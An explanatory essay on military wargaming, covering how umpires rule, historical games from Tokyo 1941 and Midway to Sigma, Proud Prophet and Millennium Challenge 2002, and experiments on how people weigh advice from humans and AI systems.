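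One game cannot show how likely a plan is to fail. Suppose one plan would fail in 30 per cent of games and another in 60 per cent. Either could easily fail in its first game, and the worse plan is only twice as likely to do so. Estimating a failure rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 games. Even that rate would not be the probability of failure in war, because every game would use the same scenario and rules, and the players would learn from earlier games. Hanson, a US Air Force officer, therefore treats results as plausible rather than predictive. He considers a game a failure if the planners' side wins and its staff finds nothing to correct.

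### How umpires reach a ruling

If a player sends 20 bombers against a ship, the umpire first decides whether they find it, given the weather and the player's orders. A table based on trials or past battles may then give each bomber a 5 per cent chance of a hit. That makes one hit on average, but the umpire rolls dice for the actual number, with a 36 per cent chance of no hits, a 38 per cent chance of one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The umpire then tells each player only what a commander in that position would know.

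A bad table misleads the players in every game, unlike an unlucky roll, which spoils only one. Umpires can check a table against records. Caffrey describes how W. R. Livermore, the major whose wargame Sherman rejected, compared German casualty tables with figures from the American Civil War and Prussia's recent wars. The tables usually understated losses, and Livermore corrected them.

Rank is a harder problem. Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, asked the most junior officer for a plan first, since few juniors would contradict a senior officer who had already spoken. A senior umpire can change any ruling, and sometimes should, for example when a freak result would end the game before the part the staff needs to practise. Hanson accepts such changes if the umpires record what they changed and why. He thinks failing to record the lesson often does more harm than overruling the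 result.

### Tokyo, 1941

Japan's Total War Research Institute opened in the autumn of 1940 to train officials for a war that would involve the whole economy and society. Its first students, promising young men from the ministries and the armed forces, arrived in April 1941. That summer they acted as the cabinet of "Blue Country", a thinly disguised Japan. In the game's papers, the United States was A, Britain was B and the Dutch East Indies were E. Prosecutors later read many of the papers to the International Military Tribunal for the Far East (1946), the court that tried Japan's wartime leaders.

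The institute's staff announced a situation covering a month or more. The students, each playing a minister, debated it and submitted their measures. The staff criticised these, added new events and moved on. By 23 August the students had played through to October 1942.

Their own reports, *Records of the Progress of Theoretical Manoeuvers for Total War No. 1*, describe a divided cabinet drifting into war. Blue invaded the Dutch East Indies on 15 November 1941 to secure oil and other materials. In December, after the Americans sank some of Blue's transports, the student playing the war minister demanded an attack on the United States, while the one playing the prime minister urged caution. A conference with the supreme command decided on war.

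Blue's first operations went well, but air raids on Tokyo burned down 32,000 houses. Blue then won a major naval battle, yet American attacks grew fiercer. By July 1942, Blue's foreign minister was certain that the Americans were using bases in the Soviet Far East. The supreme command was preparing to fight the Soviet Union as well and wanted to double the planned supply of materials, but some ministers objected that the country could not produce that much.

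In late August the institute concluded that Japan would lose any war with the United States, according to Friar Musings' blog history *Momentum to War* (2026). In the popular version, the students then told the real cabinet. Naoki Inose made the story famous in a 1983 bestseller, and Japan's public broadcaster NHK dramatized it in 2025, according to MANTANWEB's *Ryuhei Matsuda plays Emperor Showa in NHK drama*. In the synopsis on MyDramaList's *Simulation* page, the students conclude that "Japan will definitely lose". Hideki Tojo, then the war minister, reportedly replied that this was only a desk exercise and that real wars do not go according to plan. He reportedly added that Japan had beaten Russia in 1905 without being sure of winning, and told the students not to talk about their result.

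Papers from August 1941 confirm the roles, the moves and the dates, but Tojo's reply comes from what participants remembered four decades later. The forecast is also hard to find in the papers. The students who played the cabinet, the foreign minister, the war minister and the Planning Board reported growing strain but did not predict defeat. In a critique dated 28 August, the game's supervisor, Iimura, regretted that they had not decided on war with A and B sooner. He also told them they had taken the decision too lightly and should have looked harder for a last way to avoid war.

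But the court heard only excerpts, which the prosecutors had chosen to show that Japan had prepared for war. A defence lawyer pointed out that they had omitted many paragraphs of Iimura's critique, including the conclusion. A forecast of defeat would not have helped the prosecution's case. The students probably expected Japan to lose a long war, since their supply problems suggested it would, but the scene with Tojo is much less certain.

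It is also doubtful that the cabinet received formal advice. Kazuo Horiba, a former member of the institute's staff, told the International Military Tribunal for the Far East that the institute never took part in real policy and that neither the cabinet nor the General Staff used its work. Horiba had a reason to play down its importance, because the court was treating its games as evidence of a conspiracy. But *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a post-war history of Japanese planning, also states that the institute had no advisory role. Under the game's rules, however, the staff were to report results to other organisations that needed them, so ministers could have heard the forecast without requesting it.

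### Why a forecast of defeat changed nothing

Such a forecast would hardly have surprised the cabinet. Friar Musings notes that the War Ministry and army intelligence had made similar estimates. Wada, in *Japanese Perspective of Total War*, writes that Japan's leaders fully understood that they could not defeat the United States directly. The Americans made ten times as much steel, and Japan's oil stocks would last about two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the Naval General Staff, said that planning the war beyond the third year was impossible. Moriyama, in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941*, regards the idea that the Japanese were "information illiterate" as a stereotype, and the leaders did at least have the main facts about relative strength.

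Some of them used the same facts to argue for war. On 29 July 1941 Teiichi Suzuki, the head of the real Planning Board, reported that if Japan continued to depend on Britain and the United States for materials, it would run out and be unable to defend itself. Suzuki wanted Japan to seize the resources of South-East Asia instead. According to Wada, the leaders hoped that Germany and Italy would help them defeat Britain, and that the Americans would then lose the will to fight and accept a settlement.

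A minister who believed that war offered a 20 per cent chance of an acceptable settlement, and that giving way to American demands offered none, would still choose war if a forecast cut the chance to 10 per cent. To change his mind, an adviser would have to show that the chance was practically zero or that giving way was far better than the minister thought. The second argument was stronger, because a defeated Japan would lose its conquests anyway, and much else. But a game in which Blue went to war was little help in making that argument.

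Officers also had a specific reason to discount the game. Blue took the Dutch East Indies first and left the American bases in the Philippines behind its advance. By mid-August the real army and navy had rejected that order of attack as unworkable and decided to strike the Philippines and Malaya at the same time. But a better opening could not have changed the ratio of steel production. The game also favored Japan by assuming that Germany would be overwhelmingly successful against the Soviet Union in 1942. If the students predicted defeat even on that assumption, their forecast deserved more weight.

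### Midway, 1942

The institute's staff had no power over Japan's war plans, but the officers who ran the Midway game were rehearsing their own plan. The Combined Fleet already worked this way. In September 1941 its commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, was chief referee when his officers tested their plans for the Pacific, including the attack on Hawaii. From 1 to 4 May 1942 they gathered on the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse the capture of Midway, an American island base, with Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, as chief umpire.

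The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* describes what reportedly happened. The player commanding the Americans sent bombers from Midway to attack the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled two dice and ruled that the bombers had scored nine hits, enough to sink the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which kept *Akagi* afloat. *Kaga* remained sunk but reappeared in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji.

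Nobody knows what table the umpire used. If he took the total of two dice as the number of hits, he would get nine or more hits 28 per cent of the time and three or fewer 8 per cent of the time. In that case Ugaki was objecting to a table that made heavy damage normal, rather than to an unlucky roll.

There were good grounds for cutting the hits from nine to three. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the carriers from high altitude, and all missed. If 60 bombs were dropped in both the game and the battle, nine hits would be a rate of 15 per cent, and at that rate the chance of all 60 missing would be less than one in 10,000. The torpedo planes and dive bombers that flew from Midway also failed to hit a carrier, so even three hits was generous to the Americans. But Ugaki's own reasons were weaker. According to the museum, he overruled the umpire because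 he did not expect the Americans to be so aggressive and trusted the carriers to defend themselves.

The only source for the story that Ugaki changed the ruling is Mitsuo Fuchida, the airman who led the attack on Pearl Harbor and attended the game. He published it in 1951, in a book that criticised the high command. Historians have found serious errors in his other stories. For example, he wrote that the Japanese aircraft at Midway were minutes from taking off when American dive bombers arrived, but official records show that the Japanese planes were still in their hangars.

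If Fuchida was right about the game, the serious mistake came after the ruling. The American player had shown that aircraft might reach the carriers while the Japanese were busy with the island. Ugaki's staff could have accepted that those bombers would miss and still examined what would happen if a more dangerous attack arrived then, perhaps from American carriers. Nothing in Fuchida's account suggests that they did. Hanson concludes that the umpires twice rejected inconvenient outcomes, which prevented any meaningful analysis, and that the game could not have been a genuine test of the plan.

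In June, dive bombers from American carriers surprised the Japanese fleet, which lost four carriers in the battle. A more honest game might not have saved them, because no player on the *Yamato* could have known that the Americans had partly broken the Japanese naval code and knew roughly when and where to expect the attack. But after one, the staff might have searched more thoroughly for American ships or kept more aircraft ready to attack them.

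### Liverpool, 1942

In January 1942 the Royal Navy set up the Western Approaches Tactical Unit at the Liverpool headquarters that controlled the Atlantic convoy escorts. Gilbert Roberts, an officer the navy had retired because of tuberculosis, led the unit. Most of his staff were young members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens. They played out convoy battles with model ships on a floor marked like a chart. Officers commanding the escorts looked through narrow openings in screens, so they saw only what a captain might see at night.

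Roberts first studied a tactic called Buttercup. When a U-boat torpedoed a ship at night, the escorts turned outwards, lit up the sea with star shells and dropped depth charges to force the attacker to dive. The tactic made sense only if the U-boat had fired from outside the convoy. Roberts and his staff replayed past attacks and found that some of the torpedoed ships had been too far inside the convoy to be hit from outside it.

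If the escorts were 4,000 yards from the nearest column of merchant ships and the columns were 1,000 yards apart, a U-boat firing from beyond the escorts would need a torpedo with a range of at least 8,000 yards to hit a ship in the fifth column. The standard German electric torpedo ran for only about 5,500 yards, so a U-boat that hit such a ship must have been inside the escort screen. A captain who had got that far had good reason to continue into the columns, where the targets were closest. Roberts inferred that U-boats were approaching from behind on the surface, firing from among the merchant ships, then diving and letting the convoy pass over them.

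The countermove was for the escorts, on a signal, to search the water behind the convoy with asdic, the British name for sonar. If they arrived ten minutes after the attack, a submerged U-boat moving at 3 knots would have gone at most half a nautical mile, leaving them about 0.8 square nautical miles to search. A U-boat escaping on the surface at 17 knots could be anywhere within about 25 square nautical miles. If Roberts was right about the dive, the escorts had about one-thirtieth as much sea to search. Jean Laidlaw, one of the Wrens, reportedly named the move Raspberry, after the rude noise, as an insult to Hitler.

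Senior officers had reasons to doubt Roberts. He had never commanded an escort in the Atlantic, and Buttercup came from F. J. Walker, one of the navy's most successful escort commanders. Admiral Sir Percy Noble, the head of Western Approaches, reportedly arrived for a demonstration with little enthusiasm. His staff watched the U-boat escape when the unit played Buttercup and get caught when it played Raspberry. Noble told London that Roberts had found a basic error in anti-U-boat tactics, and he had Raspberry sent to the escorts. His successor, Sir Max Horton, was a former submarine captain. In a well-known story, Horton played the U-boat and lost five times in a row to a Wren named Janet Okell.

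These scenes come largely from Roberts's recollections, which Mark Williams used for a 1979 biography, so they call for some of the same caution as Fuchida's. The unit's influence on training is much better established. About 5,000 officers took its roughly week-long courses, and its staff devised further tactics as the Germans changed theirs.

Roberts was right that U-boats were attacking from inside convoys. German captains such as Otto Kretschmer had been doing so at night since 1940. It is much harder to say how many ships Raspberry saved. The demonstration showed only that it worked against a U-boat that behaved as Roberts expected. Total losses are little help. Allied shipping had its worst year of the war in 1942, partly because U-boats found so many unescorted ships off the American coast, and the fall in losses in 1943 had several possible causes besides Raspberry, including larger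 convoys. Comparing similar night attacks before and after the escorts learned Raspberry would give better evidence. The courses may have helped even if Raspberry was only slightly better than Buttercup, because escort captains who had practised the same move could carry it out together in the dark without waiting for detailed orders.

### Who could act, and at what price

| | Tokyo | Midway | Liverpool |
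|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the game | Staff of a training institute | Chief of staff of the fleet that would carry out the plan | Retired officer at the escorts' headquarters |
| Who could act on the result | Cabinet and high command, which had not asked for it | Yamamoto and Ugaki | Noble |
| Cost of acting | Giving way to American demands | A replay, and perhaps a changed or delayed operation | A new signal and some training |
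| Response | None known | Ruling reduced, plan kept | Adoption |
| Source for the decisive scene | Participants' memories | Fuchida's memory | Mainly Roberts's memory |

The main obstacle in Tokyo was probably how much Japan would have had to give up. Even if the cabinet had commissioned the game and trusted its result, acting on it would have meant abandoning policies for which Japan had been fighting in China since 1937. Noble risked very little by comparison, because if Raspberry failed, the escorts could go back to Buttercup with the next convoy.

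Changing the whole Midway operation a month before it began would have been difficult, but replaying one air attack in the wargame would have taken a few hours, and Ugaki had the authority to order it. The effort required therefore does not explain what happened. Roberts had far less authority and routinely replayed old convoy battles. He was looking for a fault in other people's tactics, while Ugaki was umpiring a plan that his own headquarters had written and was about to carry out.

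## Political wargames and military exercises from Vietnam to the present

In the 1960s the Pentagon began to use wargames to study political questions as well as battles. Sigma, a series of ten games played between 1962 and 1967, explored what would happen if the United States became more involved in South-East Asia. Teams of officials represented governments and wrote messages stating their military and diplomatic moves. A control team of experts then decided the consequences and updated the scenario. Unlike the students in Tokyo, some players held jobs in which they would soon face the same choices in reality.

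### The Sigma games of 1964

In early 1964 South Vietnam was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist insurgents whom North Vietnam supported. Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the North would withdraw its support if the United States threatened it with limited but increasing force, because its leaders would fear losing the industry they had built. Officials called this strategy *graduated pressure*.

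The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* lists three teams of about 15 players each, one for the United States and South Vietnam, one for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and one for China. A second game followed in September without the Chinese team. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, approved his own participation in a note on the *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*. The 1964 players also included CIA director John McCone, LeMay and General Earle Wheeler, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs that summer.

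Bombing did not work in either game. In one scenario the Americans began air strikes on 2 April 1965. Two weeks later the control team reported no sign that North Vietnam was halting its offensive, and Viet Cong attacks had increased. *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985) relates the recollections of Robert H. Johnson, who led a State Department study that included a game, apparently the September one. Johnson recalled that North Vietnam answered the bombing by sending more troops south, and that the game ended with the Americans still bombing and South Vietnam worse off than ever.

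The games are famous for their accuracy. Jacob Ganz, who manages a wargaming programme at Stanford University, compared their forecasts with actual events while introducing a panel of historians at the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024). The first three rows below follow his comparison.

| | In the games | In the war |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained bombing of the North begins | Early spring 1965 | 2 March 1965 |
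| US Marines land at Da Nang | 26 February 1965 | 8 March 1965 |
| American troops eventually sent | Over 500,000 | Over 500,000 |
| North Vietnam's response | More troops sent south | More troops sent south |

The matching dates are less impressive because some of the players were officials already planning to bomb the North, so the games partly reflected their own plans. The forecast that bombing would not make the North give up was correct, and it matters more because the players did not control North Vietnam's decisions. It is less certain that bombing stiffened the North's resolve, because according to Mark Moyar, one of the historians on the panel, the North sent its first complete division south soon after the American election of November 1964, before the sustained bombing began.

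The most quoted line from the 1964 reports is the game director's view that North Vietnam could probably absorb "any quantity of punishment", which appears in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024). The director was referring to what South Vietnam could then inflict with its own aircraft and commandos, not to what the US Air Force could do.

### Who objected, and why the bombing went ahead

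The reports reached cabinet officials, and some players changed their minds. McCone lost confidence in bombing. So did George Ball, the under secretary of state, who asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air attacks when a recent game had shown them to be ineffective. President Johnson probably did not see the results. Robert Johnson thought the president probably had, but Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara.

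Other officials rejected the games. LeMay complained that they gave too little weight to air power, Bundy found the results too pessimistic, and McNamara thought the games put human emotion ahead of calculations of damage. McNamara's objection looks weakest in hindsight, because the JASON scientists whose study he sponsored two years later assessed the damage and came to much the same conclusion as the games.

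A better objection was that Americans decided what North Vietnam would do. If they assumed its leaders would never yield, the game could only reproduce that assumption. Jacquelyn Schneider, who chaired the panel, suggested that some of the players drew on RAND's interviews with about 145 prisoners and defectors, which portrayed the Viet Cong as highly motivated. John McNaughton, a senior aide to McNamara who played for the North, was briefed on the interviews. But Mai Elliott, who has written a history of RAND's work in Vietnam, places the briefing after Congress authorised force that August, too late to have influenced the April game.

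Wheeler led the North Vietnamese team in the game that Robert Johnson described, and he had no obvious reason to belittle American military power. The same result appeared in several games with different players. As early as 1962, the team playing the communists explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years". But the players' judgments were not independent, since they all worked for the same government and read much the same intelligence. Officials who doubted the players had good grounds to ask for another game with a different enemy team. They had less reason to dismiss the result, because their own belief that the North would yield was also a guess about its leaders.

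Moyar makes a different complaint, correctly noting that the games mostly tested graduated pressure and not the sudden, heavy bombing the Joint Chiefs wanted. He believes that heavy bombing finally brought North Vietnam to an agreement in 1972. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, also found that the 1972 campaigns differed greatly in effect from the earlier one, which contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, non-communist South Vietnam. But by 1972 the United States was asking for much less. The agreement let American forces withdraw while North Vietnamese troops stayed in the South, so it does not show that heavy bombing in 1965 would have achieved Johnson's goal.

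Officials who accepted the games' results could still favour bombing for other reasons. Ford writes in *The US Decision to Go Big*, a CIA history, that policymakers saw bombing as the only hope of preventing a collapse of morale in South Vietnam. McNaughton argued that the United States could accept defeat if it had visibly tried to prevent it, like a good doctor with an incurable patient. A game in which the North fought on did not refute either argument. Robert Johnson's committee could not offer an alternative that would prevent a communist victory, and he recalled that policymakers would not accept a negotiated settlement because they expected it to lead to an early communist takeover.

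### Proud Prophet and the nuclear war plans

In 1983 the secretary of defence, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General John Vessey, took part in a game called Proud Prophet without the other players' knowledge, using stand-ins to deliver their decisions. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, published by the US Army War College, describes 12 days of round-the-clock play, beginning on 13 June, with several hundred participants. Thomas Schelling, who had proposed the game, led the control team. The American side used NATO's actual doctrine of flexible response and a realistic version of the national plan for nuclear war.

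The simulated war began when the Soviet team attacked Bonn, the West German capital, with a biological agent. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against airfields. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered strikes with small nuclear artillery shells, expecting this to stop them. The Soviet team replied in kind. Both sides then used larger weapons while explaining themselves over a hotline that neither trusted. Weinberger eventually ordered a general nuclear attack, and the game ended with half a billion people dead.

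Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, claims that Weinberger and Vessey "immediately" threw out many strategic concepts afterwards, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. If Bracken is right, this is one of the most important cases of leaders learning from a game.

Declassified records contradict the claim about launch on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that obtains secret government documents, traces the option through successive war plans. Planners added a version limited to land-based missiles in October 1979 and expanded it during the 1980s to include bombers and submarine missiles. A 1981 Pentagon report found the command system too slow and fragile to carry out such a launch reliably, and partly for that reason the Reagan administration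 spent the following years improving the system. Later presidents kept the launch-on-warning option.

Weinberger may still have turned against launch on warning in private, and the expansion may have come before June 1983, since the Archive dates it only to the decade. But launch on warning stayed in the war plan, and NATO kept flexible response, the doctrine the American team had followed into general war, until after the Cold War.

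The Pentagon's report on Proud Prophet is so heavily redacted that its findings remain secret, and most of the story comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create the game. Reagan's own views could also explain the administration's growing caution. An article in War on the Rocks on the administration's declassified papers describes his deep loathing of nuclear weapons and his commitment to abolishing them. The game may have reinforced this attitude among his advisers, but the evidence does not show that it changed policy.

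Retellings also exaggerate what the game showed. The summary of *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning for Our Times* (Langewiesche, 2024) states that nuclear escalation "inevitably spirals out of control". War Room cites games in 2004 and 2018 with similar endings. If escalation ran out of control only half the time, three games would still all end that way one time in eight, and people are more likely to cite the games that ended in disaster.

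The declassified part of the report contains a more modest but more reliable finding, that signals one side thinks are clear are "hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". Both teams were American and presumably shared a language and much of their training, but they misread each other, so real American and Soviet leaders would probably have misread each other more.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

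Millennium Challenge 2002 combined a wargame with real troops in the field. The US Joint Forces Command ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002 for about $250 million. According to Gaffney's *Is The U.S. Vulnerable In The Persian Gulf* (2005), 13,500 troops took part at 17 locations. The scenario was a war in 2007 against an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. The command wanted to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept in which American forces would use superior information and precise weapons to defeat an enemy quickly.

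Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force, Red. He expected the American fleet to strike first, so he attacked it without warning, using commercial ships and other unconventional means. Breeze (2025) reports in *The Art of War(games)* that he sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in about ten minutes. *The Spokesman-Review* quoted him as saying, "We looked for their weakness and put our strength against it."

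The control team ruled that the attack would not have happened and refloated the ships. It also restricted what Van Riper could do for the rest of the exercise. By his account, it told him to switch on air-defence radars where the Americans could destroy them and forbade him to fire on aircraft bringing troops ashore. He stepped down as Red's commander in protest, and the American side went on to win.

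The control team had a good reason to refloat the fleet. Thousands of troops had assembled for live training that depended on the ships, and if the war had ended on the first day, they would have had nothing to do for about three weeks. The command would also have learned nothing about the later stages of its plan. Breeze replies that a wargame should never use the same forces as a live exercise, because the organisers then cannot let any of them be lost. That is the right lesson for the next exercise, but it came too late for the control team in July 2002 because the troops were already in place.

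The team could have refloated the ships but still recorded the loss as a result. It could then have given the Americans a day to change their defences and let Van Riper attack again in the simulation while the troops trained. If the first attack had succeeded only because of a fault in the computer model, a second attempt with the fault corrected would have shown this at little extra cost.

The later restrictions are harder to defend because they affected the test of the concept itself. Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own report that Red's freedom had been reduced until the ending was scripted, which ensured an American victory, so the official account agrees with Van Riper on the main point. A spokesman nevertheless announced that the game had validated the command's major concepts. The command would send recommendations on doctrine, training and procurement to the chairman of the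 Joint Chiefs, according to iiab.live's *Millennium Challenge 2002*.

Van Riper thought the trouble had started in the planning. In his report of 21 August 2002, published as the National Security Archive's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), he quoted the official plan's definition of success as "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of the concept. The plan allowed officers to improve the concept but not to conclude that it was wrong. He also complained that the objectives used words such as "demonstrate" and "support", which described how to run an exercise rather than how to evaluate a concept.

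Confusion about the event's purpose made this worse. That month, StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2002) noted that the Pentagon was calling it a wargame, an exercise and an experiment, often in the same paragraph. A scripted ending does no harm to an exercise, which succeeds if the troops complete their training, but it makes an experiment worthless. Because the event was both, its organisers could report the smooth running of the exercise as if it were a result of the experiment.

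The Pentagon kept Van Riper's report secret for more than two decades before releasing part of it in 2024. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) described the findings as foreshadowing the challenges of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They did so only in a broad sense. Poorly equipped fighters avoided American strengths in the insurgency that followed the invasion, but Iraq sank no American fleet, and the United States overthrew its government in weeks.

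### The Marine Corps gives up its tanks

General David Berger, commandant of the US Marine Corps, announced Force Design 2030 in March 2020. In it, he cited wargames as a reason to give up much of his own service's equipment. The Corps would lose all its tanks, cut its cannon artillery from 21 batteries to five, and shrink by about 12,000 people over ten years. The savings would pay for rockets, anti-ship missiles and drones, which small units would use from islands within reach of Chinese weapons.

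The Marine Corps did adopt this advice, which was counterintuitive to many Marines but probably less so to Berger. Before he became commandant in 2019, he had led the command responsible for developing the Corps's future forces, and government strategy had already shifted towards China. The games may have persuaded him or supported a conclusion he had mostly reached. Outsiders cannot tell which, because most details of the games are secret.

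Retired generals, including Van Riper and a former commandant, Charles Krulak, objected to that secrecy in a public campaign in 2022. They also argued that Berger was preparing the Corps for one kind of war in one region, although it had usually fought in places nobody expected. They said he was giving up proven weapons before the new ones were ready, and that his plan relied on Asian governments to let Marines fire missiles from their territory.

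The first objection is the strongest, and no number of games about China could answer it. Suppose the new force would do 30 per cent better than the old one in an island war with China and 20 per cent worse everywhere else. If w is the weight that planners give to the island war, reflecting both its likelihood and its importance, the new force is better overall when

0.3 × w > 0.2 × (1 − w)

which means that w must be more than 40 per cent. Good games could improve the estimate of 30 per cent, and games set elsewhere could improve the 20. The weight is a judgement about which wars to prepare for, and it belongs to the country's political leaders as much as to the commandant. Berger's defenders could reply that they had already made it by telling the services to concentrate on China, and that the US Army still had thousands of tanks.

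After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Berger's supporters pointed to the tanks that Ukraine destroyed with missiles and drones, while his critics pointed to how much both armies depended on artillery. Neither argument settles what Marines would need on a Pacific island. Berger's successor, General Eric Smith, kept the main changes after taking over in 2023. By late 2025 the Corps had sent its new anti-ship missiles to exercises in the Philippines and had not brought back its tanks.

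A service that runs its own games has an interest in the results. In *Service Parochialism and the Defense Planning Process*, McCabe (2016) studied material from 1979 to 2014 on the annual games that the American services hold to plan their future forces. McCabe found that the games became narrower and less competitive over time, which left them more open to influence from the organising service's interests. The finding applies mainly to the Navy and Marines, because McCabe had no reports from the Air Force and few from the Army. Self-interest could also have favoured Berger's plan, because although the Corps gave up so much, it gained a distinctive role in the war the Pentagon cared about most.

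### Games about current and future wars

Governments seldom publish games about a war they are fighting, but Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive is one of the best documented cases. In December 2023, the Washington Post reported that American, British and Ukrainian officers had prepared for it with eight tabletop games. In the games' best case, Ukrainian forces would reach the Sea of Azov in 60 to 90 days. They fell far short. But Ukraine divided its forces among three lines of attack, while the Americans had wanted it to concentrate on one, so the failure does not clearly show that the games were wrong. It is more worrying that a best case became so prominent in the planning.

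Analysts can also check wargames against real fighting. Breeze compared the assumptions in public games about a war between the United States and China over Taiwan with the US Navy's operations against the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked shipping in the Red Sea. He concluded that the games underestimate how quickly a modern war uses up weapons. He also found no public game that simulated more than 30 days of such a war, and a short game can hide a shortage that would decide a long war.

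Many Taiwan games warn that the United States would run low on munitions. Schneider and Ganz wrote in 2024 that the country had not increased its stocks in response, and they compared this with the reception of the Sigma games. The comparison is imperfect because the Sigma results were secret and probably never reached the president, while newspapers and television have covered the Taiwan games and members of Congress have played one. Ignorance of the results is therefore unlikely to explain any failure to act on the Taiwan games.

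### Informing a decision or endorsing it

A game can inform a decision only if it could have come out differently. Suppose a sound concept would win 90 per cent of freely played games and an unsound one 30 per cent. A victory is then useful evidence, because it is three times as likely if the concept is sound. If the control team makes sure that the concept wins, sound and unsound concepts win equally often, so a victory is not evidence that the concept is sound. Millennium Challenge was played freely for its first ten minutes, but the victory that the command reported came from the scripted part.

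A wargame played honestly can still come too late to affect the decision. Another Sigma game, with middle-ranking players, ran from 26 to 30 July 1965, according to the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*. The proposals put to the American team included sending about 250,000 troops to South Vietnam. President Johnson had held his main meetings on that question on 21 and 22 July, and he announced a large troop increase on 28 July, during the game. The organisers had planned to brief senior officials for several hours, but the officials cut this to 30 minutes. The game's director complained about this at length in the final report.

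Leaders can also use a game to keep opponents of a policy busy. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and also a senior official, later called the planning of spring 1964 an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pressed the president to act before the election. Schneider suspects that the Sigma games served this purpose, which would explain why such senior people played them to so little effect. But Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, and the games were a small part of it. Ball and McCone also took the results seriously enough to use them in their arguments.

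Sponsors could make a wargame harder to misuse by writing down, before play begins, which results would change their plans and who would have to act on them. A sponsor who cannot name any such result has already decided and does not need the game. Joint Forces Command, for example, might have written that it would revise and retest the concept before recommending any purchases if Red sank a carrier.

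## Experiments on how people use advice

Historians cannot determine whether McNamara would have believed the Sigma games if a different team had played North Vietnam, but psychologists can test similar questions using much simpler decisions. They ask hundreds of people the same question, randomly vary the advice or the adviser, and measure how much people change their answers and whether the changes improve them.

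### Judging twice

In the standard design, the *judge-adviser system*, a person makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then makes a final one. The shift gives the *weight of advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an officer expects to lose 100 aircraft in a raid, an analyst estimates 60, and the officer settles on 84. The officer's estimate has moved 16 of the 40 aircraft separating the two figures, which gives the advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means accepting it completely.

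People usually trust their own estimate more than the adviser's. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, cites an early review that put the average weight people gave advice at 0.2 to 0.3, and a later meta-analysis of 17,296 participants that put it at 0.39. Even advisers whom experimenters presented as good received a weight of only about 0.48. These are averages, and many people either keep their first answer or switch entirely to the adviser's.

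How much this costs depends on the adviser. If both people's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the typical error of the final estimate, as a share of the judge's own, is

√((1 − w)² + w²k²)

where w is the weight of advice and k is the adviser's typical error divided by the judge's. For an equally good adviser (k = 1), the best weight is 0.5, which cuts the error to 71 per cent. A weight of 0.39 cuts it to 72 per cent, so discounting a peer is almost free. If the adviser's errors are only a third as large, the best weight is 0.9 and leaves 32 per cent of the error, while a weight of 0.39 leaves 62 per cent.

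Power makes people discount advice more. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies. In the first, 208 incoming business students rated their power and confidence at work, and their co-workers rated how readily they took advice. Two of the later studies were experiments that manipulated participants' sense of power. In all four, people with more power took less advice, apparently because they were more confident. The fourth study also found that people with more power were less accurate.

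Powerful people in the workplace survey might have taken less advice because they knew more. The experiments are better evidence of the effect of power itself, because feeling powerful for a few minutes doesn't add to anyone's knowledge of the question. But the students in the survey had an average age of 28 and about seven subordinates, so their positions were very different from a commander-in-chief's. The tendency also has exceptions, such as Harris, who had a great deal of power but promptly took the advice about evasive action.

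### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

People sometimes rely too little on advice from machines and sometimes too much. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the alternative. It typically appears after people have seen the algorithm make a mistake, according to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026). *Algorithm appreciation*, a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's, is weaker among experts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which professional forecasters gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did, and became less accurate as a result.

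*Automation bias* is the habit of accepting a system's output without checking it properly. According to *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), people are especially prone to it when they are short of time and know that the system is generally better than they are. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that organisations encourage overreliance by treating a system as authoritative. The same officer might therefore ignore a system after one embarrassing error and defer to it during a fast-moving attack.

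*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments on overreliance, with 3,132 participants. The questions were about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's answers were usually wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

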